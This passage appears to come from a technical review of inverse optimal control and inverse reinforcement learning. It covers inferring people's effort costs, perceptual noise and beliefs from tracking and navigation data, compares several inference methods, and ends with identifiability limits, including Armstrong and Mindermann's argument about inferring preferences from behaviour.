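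The error affects comparisons between conditions because it is not constant. The factor rises from 2.39 at the higher contrasts to 4.40 at the lowest, so someone using tracking to measure how much eyesight worsens at the lowest contrast would overestimate the change by about 84%. If people give up on the faintest blob, as Straub and Rothkopf suspect, a model with a constant effort weight will attribute the extra lag to worse eyesight. Alternatively, the visual system may combine information over a longer period when contrast is low.

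### Which model predicts tracking best?

The case for including effort doesn't rest only on the forced-choice comparison. Straub and Rothkopf also scored the models by WAIC, which measures predictive accuracy and allows for each model's flexibility. They turned the scores into *Akaike weights*, which divide the support among the candidates:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\Delta_i/2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\Delta_j/2)},$$

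where $\Delta_i$ is how far model $i$ falls behind the best one. The subjective actor had a weight above 0.98 for all three people. The Kalman filter's weight was too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

On their own, these high weights don't show that one model predicts movements much better than another. Against a single rival, a model needs a lead of only about 7.8 to get a weight of 0.98. That lead is equivalent to 3.9 units of log-likelihood, or 0.0004 per frame over ten trials of a thousand frames. The real leads may have been much larger, particularly over the Kalman filter.

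A reviewer also pointed out that the models treat the noise in each frame as independent, which is probably wrong for a hand recorded 60 times a second. If successive errors are correlated, a thousand frames contain less evidence than they would if the errors were independent. Straub and Rothkopf accepted that this could inflate the scores, but saw no reason for it to favour one model over another.

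Straub and Rothkopf told the reviewers that adding the effort cost improved the scores the most, and that adding mistaken beliefs improved them less. All three people therefore tracked the blob more like agents with some cost on movement than like agents trying only to stay on it.

The timing of the movements also supports the subjective actor model. Straub and Rothkopf calculated a *cross-correlogram*, which shows how strongly the cursor's velocity correlates with the blob's velocity at each delay. They simulated 20 trials from each fitted model and compared the simulated curves with people's real ones. The correlation between them was 0.86 for the subjective actor and 0.61 for the Kalman filter.

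This was partly predictable, because the Kalman filter has only one parameter and can't make a cursor lag behind a belief. A good match in timing also doesn't confirm that the subjective actor has divided the lag correctly between eyesight and effort, since an agent with the two gains swapped would match it just as well.

### Expecting the blob to keep going

The blob moved by independent random steps, so its last movement did not help predict its next. But according to the fitted subjective actor, two of the three people behaved as if the blob had a velocity that carried over from frame to frame. For the third, the velocity part of the belief was close to zero. The people also differed in how large they seemed to think the random steps were, with some estimates above the true value and some below.

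Someone who expects the blob to keep going will tend to overshoot when it doesn't, and then have to come back. But a person might also overshoot because a moving hand is hard to stop. The model leaves out the hand's momentum and assumes that the action sets the cursor's velocity directly, so fitting it may make the effects of momentum look like a mistaken belief. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask people to predict the blob's next position without moving.

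Mistaken beliefs also weaken the link between eyesight and filter gain, so perception and effort are hardest to separate in the model that the data favour. The six contrasts help to separate them. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* has since reanalysed tracking data without assuming that people behave optimally.

### Tracking with a finger or the eyes

Straub and Rothkopf also used data from three people who followed a target with a finger while a device tracked the finger's motion. The target moved randomly, with a different step size in each of five blocks. The subjective actor model had the best WAIC for two people. The bounded actor model did better for the third, which suggests that this person had a fairly accurate idea of how the target moved.

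In this experiment, Straub and Rothkopf fitted each model to four of the blocks and used it to predict the fifth. The subjective actor made the best predictions, and its estimates of perceptual uncertainty varied least between fits. A person's eyesight shouldn't depend on how far a target jumps, so if a model's estimate of $\sigma$ keeps changing between fits, it probably reflects something other than perceptual uncertainty. These results are better evidence than the Akaike weights from mouse tracking that the parameters describe the person and not only the particular recording.

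In a third dataset, one person, two macaques and a marmoset used their gaze to follow patterns of *optic flow*, the visual motion an animal sees as it moves. The subjective actor again scored best. This shows that the method can work with animals that can't be given instructions, an advantage over tasks that need them. But there were too few animals to show reliably how species differ. There was also no forced-choice measurement to compare with the estimates from fingers or gaze, so nobody knows whether those estimates are too high by a similar factor.

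### One monkey's reaches

The 2021 method, which allows noise to grow with movement, has been tested on much less real behaviour. Schultheis and colleagues applied it to an existing recording of a rhesus monkey reaching from a central position to surrounding targets, where it had to hold its hand still to get a reward. They used only the hand positions to estimate the same three costs as in their simulated reaches.

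Reaches simulated with the fitted costs closely resembled the monkey's. But the study did not measure how well they matched, compare the fit with a rival model, or predict reaches left out of the fit. Badly estimated cost weights also produced realistic hand paths in the simulations, so the estimates of the monkey's costs could be far off without anyone noticing.

Schultheis and colleagues estimated only the costs, so the fit does not measure how well the monkey saw, and any mistake in the assumed noise would have affected the cost estimates. They had no real eye movements to fit, and tested the method on eye movements only in simulation.

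### Finding the way back

*Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions of spatial uncertainties* (Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf, 2024) presents a more ambitious model of real behaviour, covering five experiments from three earlier studies. In each, people walked to three places in turn, waited in the dark for 8 to 20 seconds, and then tried to return to the first. On some trials the experimenters removed the landmarks, and on others they turned people around in a chair so that only the landmarks could help. On the remaining trials they either left both the landmarks and people's sense of direction intact or secretly rotated the landmarks during the wait.

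The model agent has a Gaussian belief about its own position and direction and about where the landmarks and goals are. It plans a few moments ahead by predicting how its uncertainty will change, and replans as it walks. Unlike an agent that follows an iterative LQG plan, it can therefore go looking for a landmark if it becomes more lost than it expected. Leaving out an extra charge for walking and turning at the same time, its cost is

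$$J = \sum_t \Big[ w_1 \lVert \hat p_t - \hat g_t \rVert^2 + w_2 \operatorname{tr} P_t^{\text{self}} + w_3 \operatorname{tr} P_t^{\text{map}} + w_4 \lVert u_t \rVert^2 \Big],$$

where $\hat p_t$ and $\hat g_t$ are where the agent believes it is and where it believes the goal is. The two middle terms add up the variances in its beliefs about itself and about its surroundings. Because uncertainty is itself a cost, this agent would seek information even when it had no use for it.

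Kessler and colleagues assumed these costs rather than inferring them. An inverse method would have to simulate all 5,672 trials for every set of parameters it tried. Each trial takes 5 to 10 minutes on a single processor core, so simulating them all once takes about 470 to 950 processor hours. Kessler and colleagues instead adjusted the cost weights by hand until the simulated paths resembled recorded ones. They took some of the noise levels from earlier research and tuned others until the model's stopping points matched those in one of the experiments. They then kept all the parameters fixed for the other four experiments.

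The transfer to the other experiments worked fairly well. The spread of stopping points did not differ significantly between the model and people in any of the five experiments. The full pattern of stopping points differed significantly in the two experiments with the most data, but not in the other three. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to the larger samples. They may be right, but then the three apparent matches may partly reflect tests too weak to detect a mismatch.

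When the landmarks were rotated, people mostly walked in the direction the landmarks indicated, yet their stopping points were less scattered than when they had only one source of information. Researchers had regarded this as suboptimal, because someone combining two equally trusted cues should head somewhere between them. In the model, turning round leaves the agent unsure which way it is facing. When it sees the landmarks, it corrects its sense of direction to agree with them, then uses them to walk steadily towards the wrong place. The model reproduced people's average direction for rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. At 90 degrees, some people noticed the rotation and ignored the landmarks, which the model can't do.

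Kessler and colleagues also removed each source of noise in turn and found that fading memory for places had the most influence on where people stopped. This is plausible after a wait in the dark, but the rate of fading was the noise parameter with the least independent evidence behind it. They chose it freely after constraining the noise in the senses and muscles.

In one of their checks, varying the cost weights between 0 and 10 made little difference to the stopping points in the experiment they used for tuning. Those stopping points therefore contain little information about the costs, however many trials there are, and an observer would need the whole path to infer them.

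### From the laboratory to rough ground and the clinic

Whole paths can also fail to show which explanation of behaviour is right. In his thesis, Straub compared two explanations of how people walk to intercept a moving target. In one, the walker is an optimal agent that predicts where the target will be. In the other, the walker follows a simple rule for reacting to what they see, with no internal model of the world. Both reproduced people's average paths equally well, so average behaviour didn't distinguish between them, as with the mouse tracker. When Straub added realistic noise and delays, however, the simple rule soon performed badly.

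In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) propose using inverse models to study behaviour outside the laboratory. Their leading example is walking over rough ground. Walkers look about 1.5 seconds ahead, choose paths that suit at least their next five steps, and detour to avoid steep changes in height. How far they will detour depends on their leg length, which suggests that they weigh costs specific to their own bodies. An inverse method could in principle estimate those costs for each walker. Rothkopf and Hayhoe recommend starting with laboratory tasks that have the same structure but let the experimenter control the uncertainty.

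The 2022 method may be used with patients sooner, because it needs only a few minutes of tracking. Hermann, Benke and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol TransTAM*, plan to follow at least 200 people with depression, anxiety and related disorders through cognitive behavioural therapy at two German clinics. Before treatment, they will use tracking to infer each patient's motor variability, effort costs and beliefs about how the target moves. They will also take many other measurements, including brain scans. They will record symptoms before therapy, after 20 to 24 sessions and at the end, to find out which measurements predict improvement. The protocol contains no results yet.

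There is good reason to try the method on patients, since Hermann and colleagues cite evidence that people with major depression find physical effort more taxing and that people move less variably when they are anxious. But the effort weight in the tracking model is a ratio. If a patient minimises $a(p-q)^2 + e\,u^2$, the observer can estimate only $c = e/a$. A patient who finds movement twice as tiring (double $e$) will get the same score as one who cares half as much about staying on the target (half $a$), and depression could plausibly cause either. The score might still help to predict who benefits from therapy, but a clinician couldn't take a high value as evidence that moving is hard for that patient.

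## What other methods address the same problem?

The tracking studies needed only a record of positions, because the observer assumed that people act optimally and worked out the rest. Some other methods need a record of the agent's actions, or even of what it observed, but can handle an agent that is wrong about how the world works. The newest method doesn't assume optimality, so it doesn't infer costs.

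### When the agent's observations are on record

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends Ng and Russell's algorithms to POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations. The observer infers only the reward, and must already know how the world changes and how reliable the agent's senses are. The observer also needs either the agent's complete policy or a log of its actions and observations from which to reconstruct its beliefs.

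Some machines can supply such a log, though few animals could. One of Choi and Kim's examples is a program that holds spoken conversations, where the observations are the speech recogniser's guesses about what the user said. Human experts may have written the program's policy by hand, but they usually can't write down the reward that would justify it, including how to weigh the nuisance of another question against the risk of a misunderstanding.

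The inferred reward has to make the recorded policy at least as good as every alternative. A POMDP has infinitely many policies, because each must choose an action for every possible belief. Choi and Kim therefore compare the recorded policy only with close variants of itself. For a navigation task with 20 states and 11 possible observations, their simplest scheme would still require $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ variants. Using a theorem from earlier POMDP work, they instead changed the response to one observation at a time, which left 3,260 variants, and the computation took about six seconds.

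Many rewards usually pass this test. In a standard puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Listening loses the agent 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. The best policy is to listen until one door has a 97% chance of hiding the prize, then open it. Cutting the prize to 5.68 points leaves this policy unchanged, so an observer can't use behaviour to distinguish the two rewards. Giving the agent 3.05 points for listening, instead of taking 1 away, is a slightly smaller numerical change, but it produces a different policy that earns about half as much under the true reward.

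Choi and Kim therefore judge an inferred reward by the policy it leads to. But a reward that makes the recorded policy optimal can also make a worse policy optimal. In a task where a rover collects rocks, the recorded policy was optimal for the inferred reward, but so was another policy that scored 13.42 points lower on the true reward, which gives 10 points for a good rock.

### Agents with the wrong idea of the world

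*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) treats odd behaviour as a sensible response to a mistaken belief. It assumes that the agent chooses the best actions given its beliefs about the world. The observer then infers both those beliefs and the agent's rewards.

Their simulated agent forages from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a colour on each box gives imperfect evidence of whether there is any inside. The agent loses 0.3 of a food reward each time it opens a box and 0.2 for each step of travel. It also has several wrong beliefs about the task, such as that food appears in the first box with a probability of 0.2 per time step, when the true probability is 0.15.

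This design largely avoids the problem of hidden observations, because the ambiguity is in the colours, which the experimenter can record, and Wu and colleagues assume that the noise in the animal's own senses is small by comparison. The method wouldn't suit the mouse tracker, where the observer wants to measure the noise in the person's eyesight.

Wu and colleagues sort the agent's possible beliefs into a limited number of bins to make the calculation manageable. They also make its choices slightly random, because a strictly optimal agent switches abruptly between actions as its parameters change, and a gradient-based search would then have no slope to follow. The observer then uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first estimates what the agent probably believed at each moment, given the current parameters. The second adjusts the parameters to make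 those beliefs and the recorded actions more probable.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the truth, but the inferred agent was too optimistic about finding food and its cost for opening a box was too high. These errors partly cancelled out, because expecting more food should make an agent open the boxes more often, while a higher cost makes it open them less often. When Wu and colleagues simulated an agent with the inferred parameters, its behaviour closely resembled the original's.

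*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to record observations and extended the method to continuous movement, but the observer still needs the states and the actions.

Kwon and colleagues train one neural network to act well under all candidate sets of parameters, because solving a nonlinear control problem again for each set would be slow. The network takes the agent's belief and the parameters as inputs, and learns by trial and error with new parameters in every episode. The observer can then enter any candidate parameters and immediately get the corresponding policy.

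The observer then has to deal with the missing observations. Using the current parameters, they draw 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have had, and use an extended Kalman filter to work out the beliefs that would have followed. They look for parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{l=1}^{50} \sum_t \Big[ \log p\big(y_t^{(l)} \mid x_t, \theta\big) + \log \pi\big(u_t \mid b_t^{(l)}, \theta\big) \Big],$$

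where $l$ numbers the sequences, then draw new sequences and repeat. The first term scores the imagined observations against the recorded states. The second scores the recorded actions against the imagined beliefs, which is why the method can't do without the actions.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of an existing experiment, in which an animal steers through a virtual landscape towards a "firefly" that blinks once and disappears. The animal can judge its speed from the movement of the ground but has no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its position. The method recovered the simulated agent's parameters closely from 500 short journeys. The agent belonged to the family of agents that the observer was considering, as in most of the tests described so far.

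*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) was the first paper to apply inverse rational control to experimental data. The monkeys steered with a joystick, whose position is much easier to record than a muscle command. However, that position already includes motor noise, like that of a mouse cursor. This probably matters less for slow steering than for fast tracking.

Allowing for mistaken beliefs also makes costs harder to identify. In the tracking example, agent A disliked effort and agent C overestimated its own sensory noise, but their behaviour looked exactly the same. Inverse rational control allows for both explanations, which is more realistic than assuming that people know their own noise, but it can't distinguish between them when both fit the data equally well.

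### Methods for linear systems

Researchers had already extended maximum causal entropy (MCE) to POMDPs, but the calculations were too complex for wide use. *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* (Chen and Ziebart, 2015) makes them much easier by focusing on LQG problems, where a Kalman filter condenses everything the agent has seen into a single Gaussian belief. Chen and Ziebart show that the method's predictions are closely connected to the ordinary optimal control laws, much as the tracker's MCE policy was centred on the optimal action. They tested the method on synthetic and real data. Their aim was to estimate the agent's control policy from demonstrations, so the method is better suited to predicting what an agent will do than to separating the sources of its variability.

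Karg and colleagues' method doesn't need recordings of the agent's actions or observations. The observer records the same movement many times and calculates the mean and covariance of the measured states at each time step. The method then solves the agent's control problem for a candidate set of costs and noise levels, which gives predicted means and covariances. It adjusts the candidate and repeats the calculation until the predictions match the measurements. The method allows signal-dependent noise, but the dynamics must be linear and known, so it usually represents the hand as a single moving mass instead of modelling a jointed arm.

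The method in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* alternated between fitting the costs and fitting the noise, and took nearly a day on an ordinary computer. Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, replaced it with a search that was nearly 33 times as fast in a simulated example, and proved that the new search converges on the best overall fit. This is useful when nobody knows whether the person is acting optimally. A poor fit from an ordinary search could mean either that the model is wrong or that the search stopped too early, whereas a poor fit from a search that is sure to find the best one means that the model is wrong.

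Repeated reaches have an advantage over tracking for inferring costs. In an LQG model, a person who starts with an accurate belief about their hand and the target will, on average, keep an accurate belief. Their average path therefore depends only on the costs, not on the filter gain. In tracking, the dot's unexpected steps make both the filter gain and the control gain affect the movement, so the observer can confuse one with the other.

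But means and covariances at single moments leave out how an error in one frame relates to the error in the next. For example, agent A, which sees well and dislikes effort ($\sigma^2 = 1$, $c = 4$), could have a motor variance of 0.51, and agent B, which sees poorly and minds effort less ($\sigma^2 = 4$, $c = 1$), could have a motor variance of 0.25. Once tracking has settled, the two agents would have the same lag, and their cursors would vary around the average path with the same variance of 0.99. Only the correlation between successive frames would differ, at 0.64 for A and 0.68 for B. A likelihood computed over the sequence of frames uses this difference, while a method that matches only the position statistics of each frame can't.

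The first few frames would help tell the agents apart. If both agents start each trial knowing exactly where the dot is, the variance of their first movement comes only from the hand, and is twice as large for A. Karg and colleagues designed their method for movements towards a goal, which have a clear start, so this limitation should matter less for those movements than for long tracking trials.

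### Learning the best response once

For single decisions, such as how far to throw a beanbag, Straub, Niehues and colleagues trained a neural network that also takes the agent's parameters as an input. They call this approach *amortised* because the observer does the computationally intensive part once and then reuses the result.

The researchers train the network without working out the best actions in advance. In each round, they pick a random set of parameters and a random sensory reading, and the network outputs an action. They then sample situations that could have produced the reading, calculate the action's average cost in those situations, and adjust the network to reduce it. After 500,000 rounds, which took 10 minutes, the network chose nearly optimal actions across the range of parameters.

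The observer can then treat the network as a formula for the agent's behaviour. Drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior took 10 seconds for a typical dataset of 60 trials. The posteriors from the network agreed closely with the exact ones when the cost was simple enough for an exact solution. Straub, Niehues and colleagues also used the method to compare cost functions on human data from three tasks.

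The method needs only each stimulus and the person's response to it. The model includes random variation between the intended action and the response, so the observer doesn't need to see the intended action. But it treats each trial as a separate decision, with no belief carried over from one moment to the next. Kwon and colleagues' network handles sequences, but has to learn from the delayed consequences of its actions, which is harder. With either network, an observer should check its accuracy across the whole range of parameters, because they could mistake the network's errors for traits of the agent.

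### Fitting gains instead of costs

*Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026), a conference abstract, presents a method that doesn't assume a cost function. No full paper seems to have appeared yet. Like the mouse tracker, the model has a filter that feeds a controller, but the gains of both are free parameters that needn't be optimal.

The method uses EM, like Wu and colleagues', but with exact formulas and no bins. One step uses the recording to estimate the person's belief in every frame. The other re-estimates the gains, which are how strongly the cursor followed the belief and how strongly the belief followed the dot. Fitting several people's data took less than five minutes on a laptop. Straub and Rothkopf's analysis of tracking uses random sampling, which is slower, but it also estimates the cost of effort.

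The table compares the methods, with Straub and colleagues' 2023 method in the last row.

| Method | What the observer records | Dynamics | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim | policy, or actions and observations | finite states and actions | rewards |
| Chen and Ziebart | demonstrations of control | linear | control policy |
| Wu and colleagues | actions and observations | finite, with beliefs in bins | rewards, mistaken beliefs about the world |
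| Kwon and colleagues | states and actions | nonlinear | rewards, mistaken beliefs about the world |
| Karg and colleagues | some of the states, over many repetitions | linear, signal-dependent noise | costs, noise |
| Straub, Niehues and colleagues | stimuli and responses | single decisions | costs, prior beliefs, noise |
| *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters* | tracking data | linear | gains, beliefs, noise |
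| Straub and colleagues (2023) | states | nonlinear | costs, noise |

The 2026 method's errors on simulated agents are below 5%, which is smaller than one might expect. Without assuming optimality, the basic tracker has pairs of agents, such as A and D, that no recording can tell apart, and the 2026 method also includes internal noise, which the observer must infer too. A full paper would need to explain what rules out the second solution. The person's blurred view of the cursor might rule it out, or the search might have started close to the right answer.

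The researchers applied the method to human tracking data and found that people's controller gains fell as the target became harder to see. An ordinary LQG agent's controller gain wouldn't fall, because it doesn't depend on how well the agent sees the target. People's filter gains didn't change steadily in one direction. In the abstract, the researchers attribute both patterns to sensory noise and internal noise rising together. This makes sense for the filter, because more sensory noise is a reason to trust new readings less, while more noise in the agent's belief is a reason to trust them more.

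The finding may help explain why Straub and Rothkopf's estimates of perceptual uncertainty, from the same experiment by Bonnen and colleagues, were furthest from the forced-choice values at the lowest contrast. Their model used a single effort weight, so it couldn't lower the controller gain for faint targets. The finding also undermines the idea of making the dot fainter to find out which gain belongs to the controller.

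### What is lost without optimality?

A gain describes what a person does but not why. Suppose someone's controller gain falls from 0.618 to 0.390 when the dot becomes faint. In the basic tracker, the observer can convert a gain into an effort weight with

$$c = \frac{1}{L^2} - \frac{1}{L},$$

which gives a rise from 1 to 4. Taken literally, the person now finds moving the mouse four times as costly, relative to missing the dot. They may have stopped trying so hard. But internal noise could produce the same drop. If it exaggerates the gaps the person perceives, so that the real gap is on average only 63% of the perceived one, they should respond about 63% as strongly, ignoring any effects on later frames. Their costs wouldn't have changed at all.

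The 2026 result is therefore evidence against ordinary LQG, but not necessarily against optimality. Damiani and colleagues showed that internal noise changes which gains are best, so lower gains for faint targets could be optimal for someone with this noise. To test this, researchers would have to calculate the best gains for the fitted noise levels and compare them with the gains people used.

Gains also depend on the task. If the dot's steps double in size, a person with $\sigma^2 = 1$ who knows about the change should raise their filter gain from 0.618 to 0.828. An observer who has estimated $\sigma$ can predict the new gain, but one who has only the old gain has to collect new data. Gains may be enough to describe how a patient's tracking changes over time on one fixed task. But the observer needs a model of how costs determine gains to predict what the same patient would do with a heavier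 mouse.

One way to get the benefits of both approaches is to fit the gains first and look for costs afterwards. In the basic tracker, a single controller gain is a weak test of optimality, because every value between 0 and 1 is optimal for some effort weight. Several conditions provide a better test, since the same effort weight should explain them all. If it doesn't, the observer can consider internal noise, mistaken beliefs or a loss of motivation, without having built any of these into the original estimates. Paying more for accuracy would help to identify a loss of motivation, because it should raise the controller gain of someone who had stopped trying more than that of someone who was already trying hard and whose low gain was a response to internal noise.

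## When does the inference fail, and what does a wrong model do to it?

An estimate of someone's costs can be wrong because the recording is too short, because several costs predict the same behaviour, or because the observer's model of the person is false. A longer recording fixes only the first problem. It can't distinguish between costs that predict the same behaviour, and if the model is false, it makes the observer more confident in a wrong answer.

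### Too little data, and a precise wrong answer

Suppose someone tracking a dot with a mouse sees the dot and cursor perfectly and has an effort weight of $c = 2$, which gives a controller gain of 0.5. The dot's steps have variance 1 and the motor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The observer estimates the gain by comparing each cursor movement with the gap between dot and cursor just before it, then converts the gain into an effort weight. The typical error in the estimate of $c$ is about 0.46 after 100 frames, 0.15 after 1,000, and 0.05 after 10,000.

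Suppose another person also sees perfectly but looks only one frame ahead. This person chooses the movement $u$ that minimises $cu^2 + (d-u)^2$, where $d$ is the gap and $c$ is the effort weight, so their gain is $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, the gain is again 0.5. After 10,000 frames, an observer who assumes that everyone plans for the whole trial will report an effort weight of 2.00 with a typical error of 0.05, although the true value is 1.

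A short-sighted person with effort weight $c$ tracks exactly like a far-sighted person with effort weight $c(1+c)$. If we wrongly assume that a short-sighted person is far-sighted, we therefore infer an effort weight of $c(1+c)$ instead of $c$. This error grows with $c$. When the true weight is 4, for example, we infer 20.

### Different costs, same behaviour

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number never changes what an optimal agent does, so the tracker's effort weight is only a ratio. A tracker who minimises $d^2 + 2u^2$ and one who minimises $10d^2 + 20u^2$ both close half the gap in each frame.

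Costs that differ in more than scale can also produce the same behaviour. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) give the example of an agent for which doing nothing is optimal whether an action $a$ costs $a^2$ or $a^4$.

Two quadratic costs can also give the same controller in a task that requires movement. Suppose one tracker minimises the sum of $d^2 + u^2$ and another minimises the sum of $d^2 + du + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2$. The second person seems to mind effort half as much but to dislike moving towards the dot when it is far away. Both have a controller gain of 0.618. In each frame, their costs differ by

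$$du - \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-u)^2,$$

which is half the squared gap before the movement minus half the squared gap after it. Over a trial, the "after" term in one frame cancels the "before" term in the next. The dot's steps and the motor noise add only a constant to the expected total, so the difference depends only on how the trial starts and ends. In a long trial, that has almost no effect on behaviour.

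An observer who uses the cost $d^2 + cu^2$ avoids this ambiguity by assuming there is no $du$ term. The assumption is sensible, but no recording of this task can test it. Similarly, to distinguish agent A, which dislikes effort, from an agent that overestimates its own sensory noise, an observer must assume that agents know how noisy their senses are.

### How maximum causal entropy fixes the scale

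A maximum causal entropy (MCE) agent's choices vary less when every cost is scaled up, because mistakes then carry a higher cost. An observer who can measure this variance can therefore estimate the absolute size of the costs.

To infer how much someone cares about accuracy and effort, the observer has to assume a known temperature and that choices vary only in the way MCE predicts. Someone who is tired or distracted may choose less consistently without caring any less about the result. If the variance of their choices doubles, an observer who keeps the temperature at 1 will conclude that the person cares half as much about both accuracy and effort. Comparing how much two people care also requires assuming that they have the same temperature.

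MCE doesn't help with the $du$ example. For both trackers, deviating from the best movement raises the total cost by 2.618 times the square of the deviation, so their choices are equally random as well as the same on average.

### What the consistency theorems prove

An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates approach the truth as the amount of data grows. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proved a consistency result for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. They assume that the agent sees the true state and follows a fixed, deterministic rule that minimises its expected future cost, with later costs counting for less. They also assume that the observer records both states and actions, knows the dynamics, and knows that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The recordings must start from states across the whole possible range, and the dynamics must vary smoothly with the state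 and the action.

For any candidate cost $\ell$ and value function $V$, which gives the cost still to come from each state, they define

$$\psi(x,a) = \ell(x,a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x') \mid x,a\big] - V(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the discount factor. With the true cost and its value function, $\psi$ is the extra cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the agent's own actions and never negative. The observer therefore looks for weights and a function $V$ that keep $\psi$ from going below zero anywhere and make its average over the recorded actions as small as possible.

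A constant cost would pass this test for any behaviour. To exclude it, Wang and colleagues require the total of $\psi$ over all possible states and actions to be at least 1. They then approximate the unknown functions with polynomials, which makes the search a convex problem. An optimiser can't get stuck on an inferior solution to a convex problem, unlike when it maximises the likelihoods described earlier.

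According to the theorem, as the polynomials become more flexible and the data grow, the average of $\psi$ over the agent's behaviour approaches zero, which means the behaviour becomes optimal for the estimated cost. But the estimated cost may not be the agent's own, because the estimated weights converge on the true ones only if no other weights, apart from multiples of the true ones, explain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues leave the question of when this condition holds to future research.

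Their simulations also show that more data can't remove all of the error. For an inverted pendulum, the error in the cost weights fell quickly up to about 100 recorded samples, then levelled off at around 5%. More flexible polynomials lowered it to around 2%. The remaining error came from the approximation, as can happen when an observer linearises a nonlinear system.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to recordings with measurement error. Their method first corrects the averages calculated from the data. For example, if the recorded positions have a mean square of 1.2 and the camera adds error with a variance of 0.2, the true mean square is 1.0. This works only if the error is independent of the behaviour. The new theorem also covers systems without random disturbances and agents that choose at random among optimal actions. In 100 simulated linear problems, the errors in the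 two weights on the state had standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115, with the vector of cost weights scaled to length 1.

Neither theorem covers an agent with noisy perception or unrecorded actions. A tracker who misjudges the dot's position takes actions that aren't optimal for the true state, so the average of $\psi$ wouldn't reach zero even with the true cost. The 2025 paper lists partially observed states and unmeasured actions as topics for future work. Straub and colleagues' 2023 method handles both, but the evidence for it comes from simulations.

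### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

The short-sighted tracker is a simple case of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat in general. They are concerned with AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them and then act on it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases and limitations.
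2. Behaviour is evidence only about the two in combination. An observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation would still know only that the planner and the reward together produce that behaviour.
3. For any reward, there is some planner that produces the behaviour. One example is a planner that acts in the same way whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
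4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.
5. An explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself.

The tracker who closes half the gap in each frame illustrates the fourth step. This person may want nothing and close half the gap out of habit, may want to close exactly half the gap, or may hate doing so and always choose the worst available action. A short program can generate any of these explanations from a description of the behaviour. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than these three.

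Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A tracker who wants to stay on the dot and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to be as far away as possible and plans as badly as possible. The two explanations differ only in two signs, so neither is much simpler than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about simplicity for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. The fifth step is a conjecture, for which they give three reasons. A reasonable explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even for one person over time. Finally, nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from biases, despite a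 very long search. These are reasonable grounds, but the problem of opposite rewards remains even if the conjecture is false.

If a machine pursues a reward only because that reward is compatible with someone's behaviour, the resulting loss, measured by the person's real reward, could be at least half as large as the worst possible loss. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can have different biases in different situations.

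Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions about rationality can separate preferences from biases. People often reach the same judgements about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would allow the rest to be inferred.

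Inverse optimal control already makes an assumption of this kind, that the agent acts optimally given its noise and beliefs. Few people would object to ruling out the tracker who hates the dot, but the assumption also rules out the short-sighted tracker, which is much harder to justify. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that people follow the dot because they want to, but good reason to doubt an exact effort weight that depends on how far ahead they plan.

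### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate study what happens when the observer assumes the wrong relationship between rewards and behaviour, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and again in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

In the tracker, an MCE observer who is wrong about the temperature misjudges the size of all the costs but not the ratio of effort to accuracy, so they can still work out which movement the person would prefer. Being wrong about how far ahead the person plans is a much worse mistake, because the observer then gets that ratio wrong.

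A false model can even rule out the truth. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. The shortest route to A passes close to shark-infested water, and entering that water carries a penalty of 100. The ship always goes where the captain steers, but the captain is under mental strain and likely to make mistakes, so the captain heads for B by a route with more room for error.

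Standard inverse reinforcement learning finds every reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal for someone who doesn't make mistakes. The captain's true reward isn't one of them, because someone with that reward who made no mistakes would sail to A. This method therefore can't infer the true reward, even if the observer knows the captain's policy exactly. Çelikok and colleagues instead define the possible rewards using a model in which departing from an easy, habitual policy has a mental cost.

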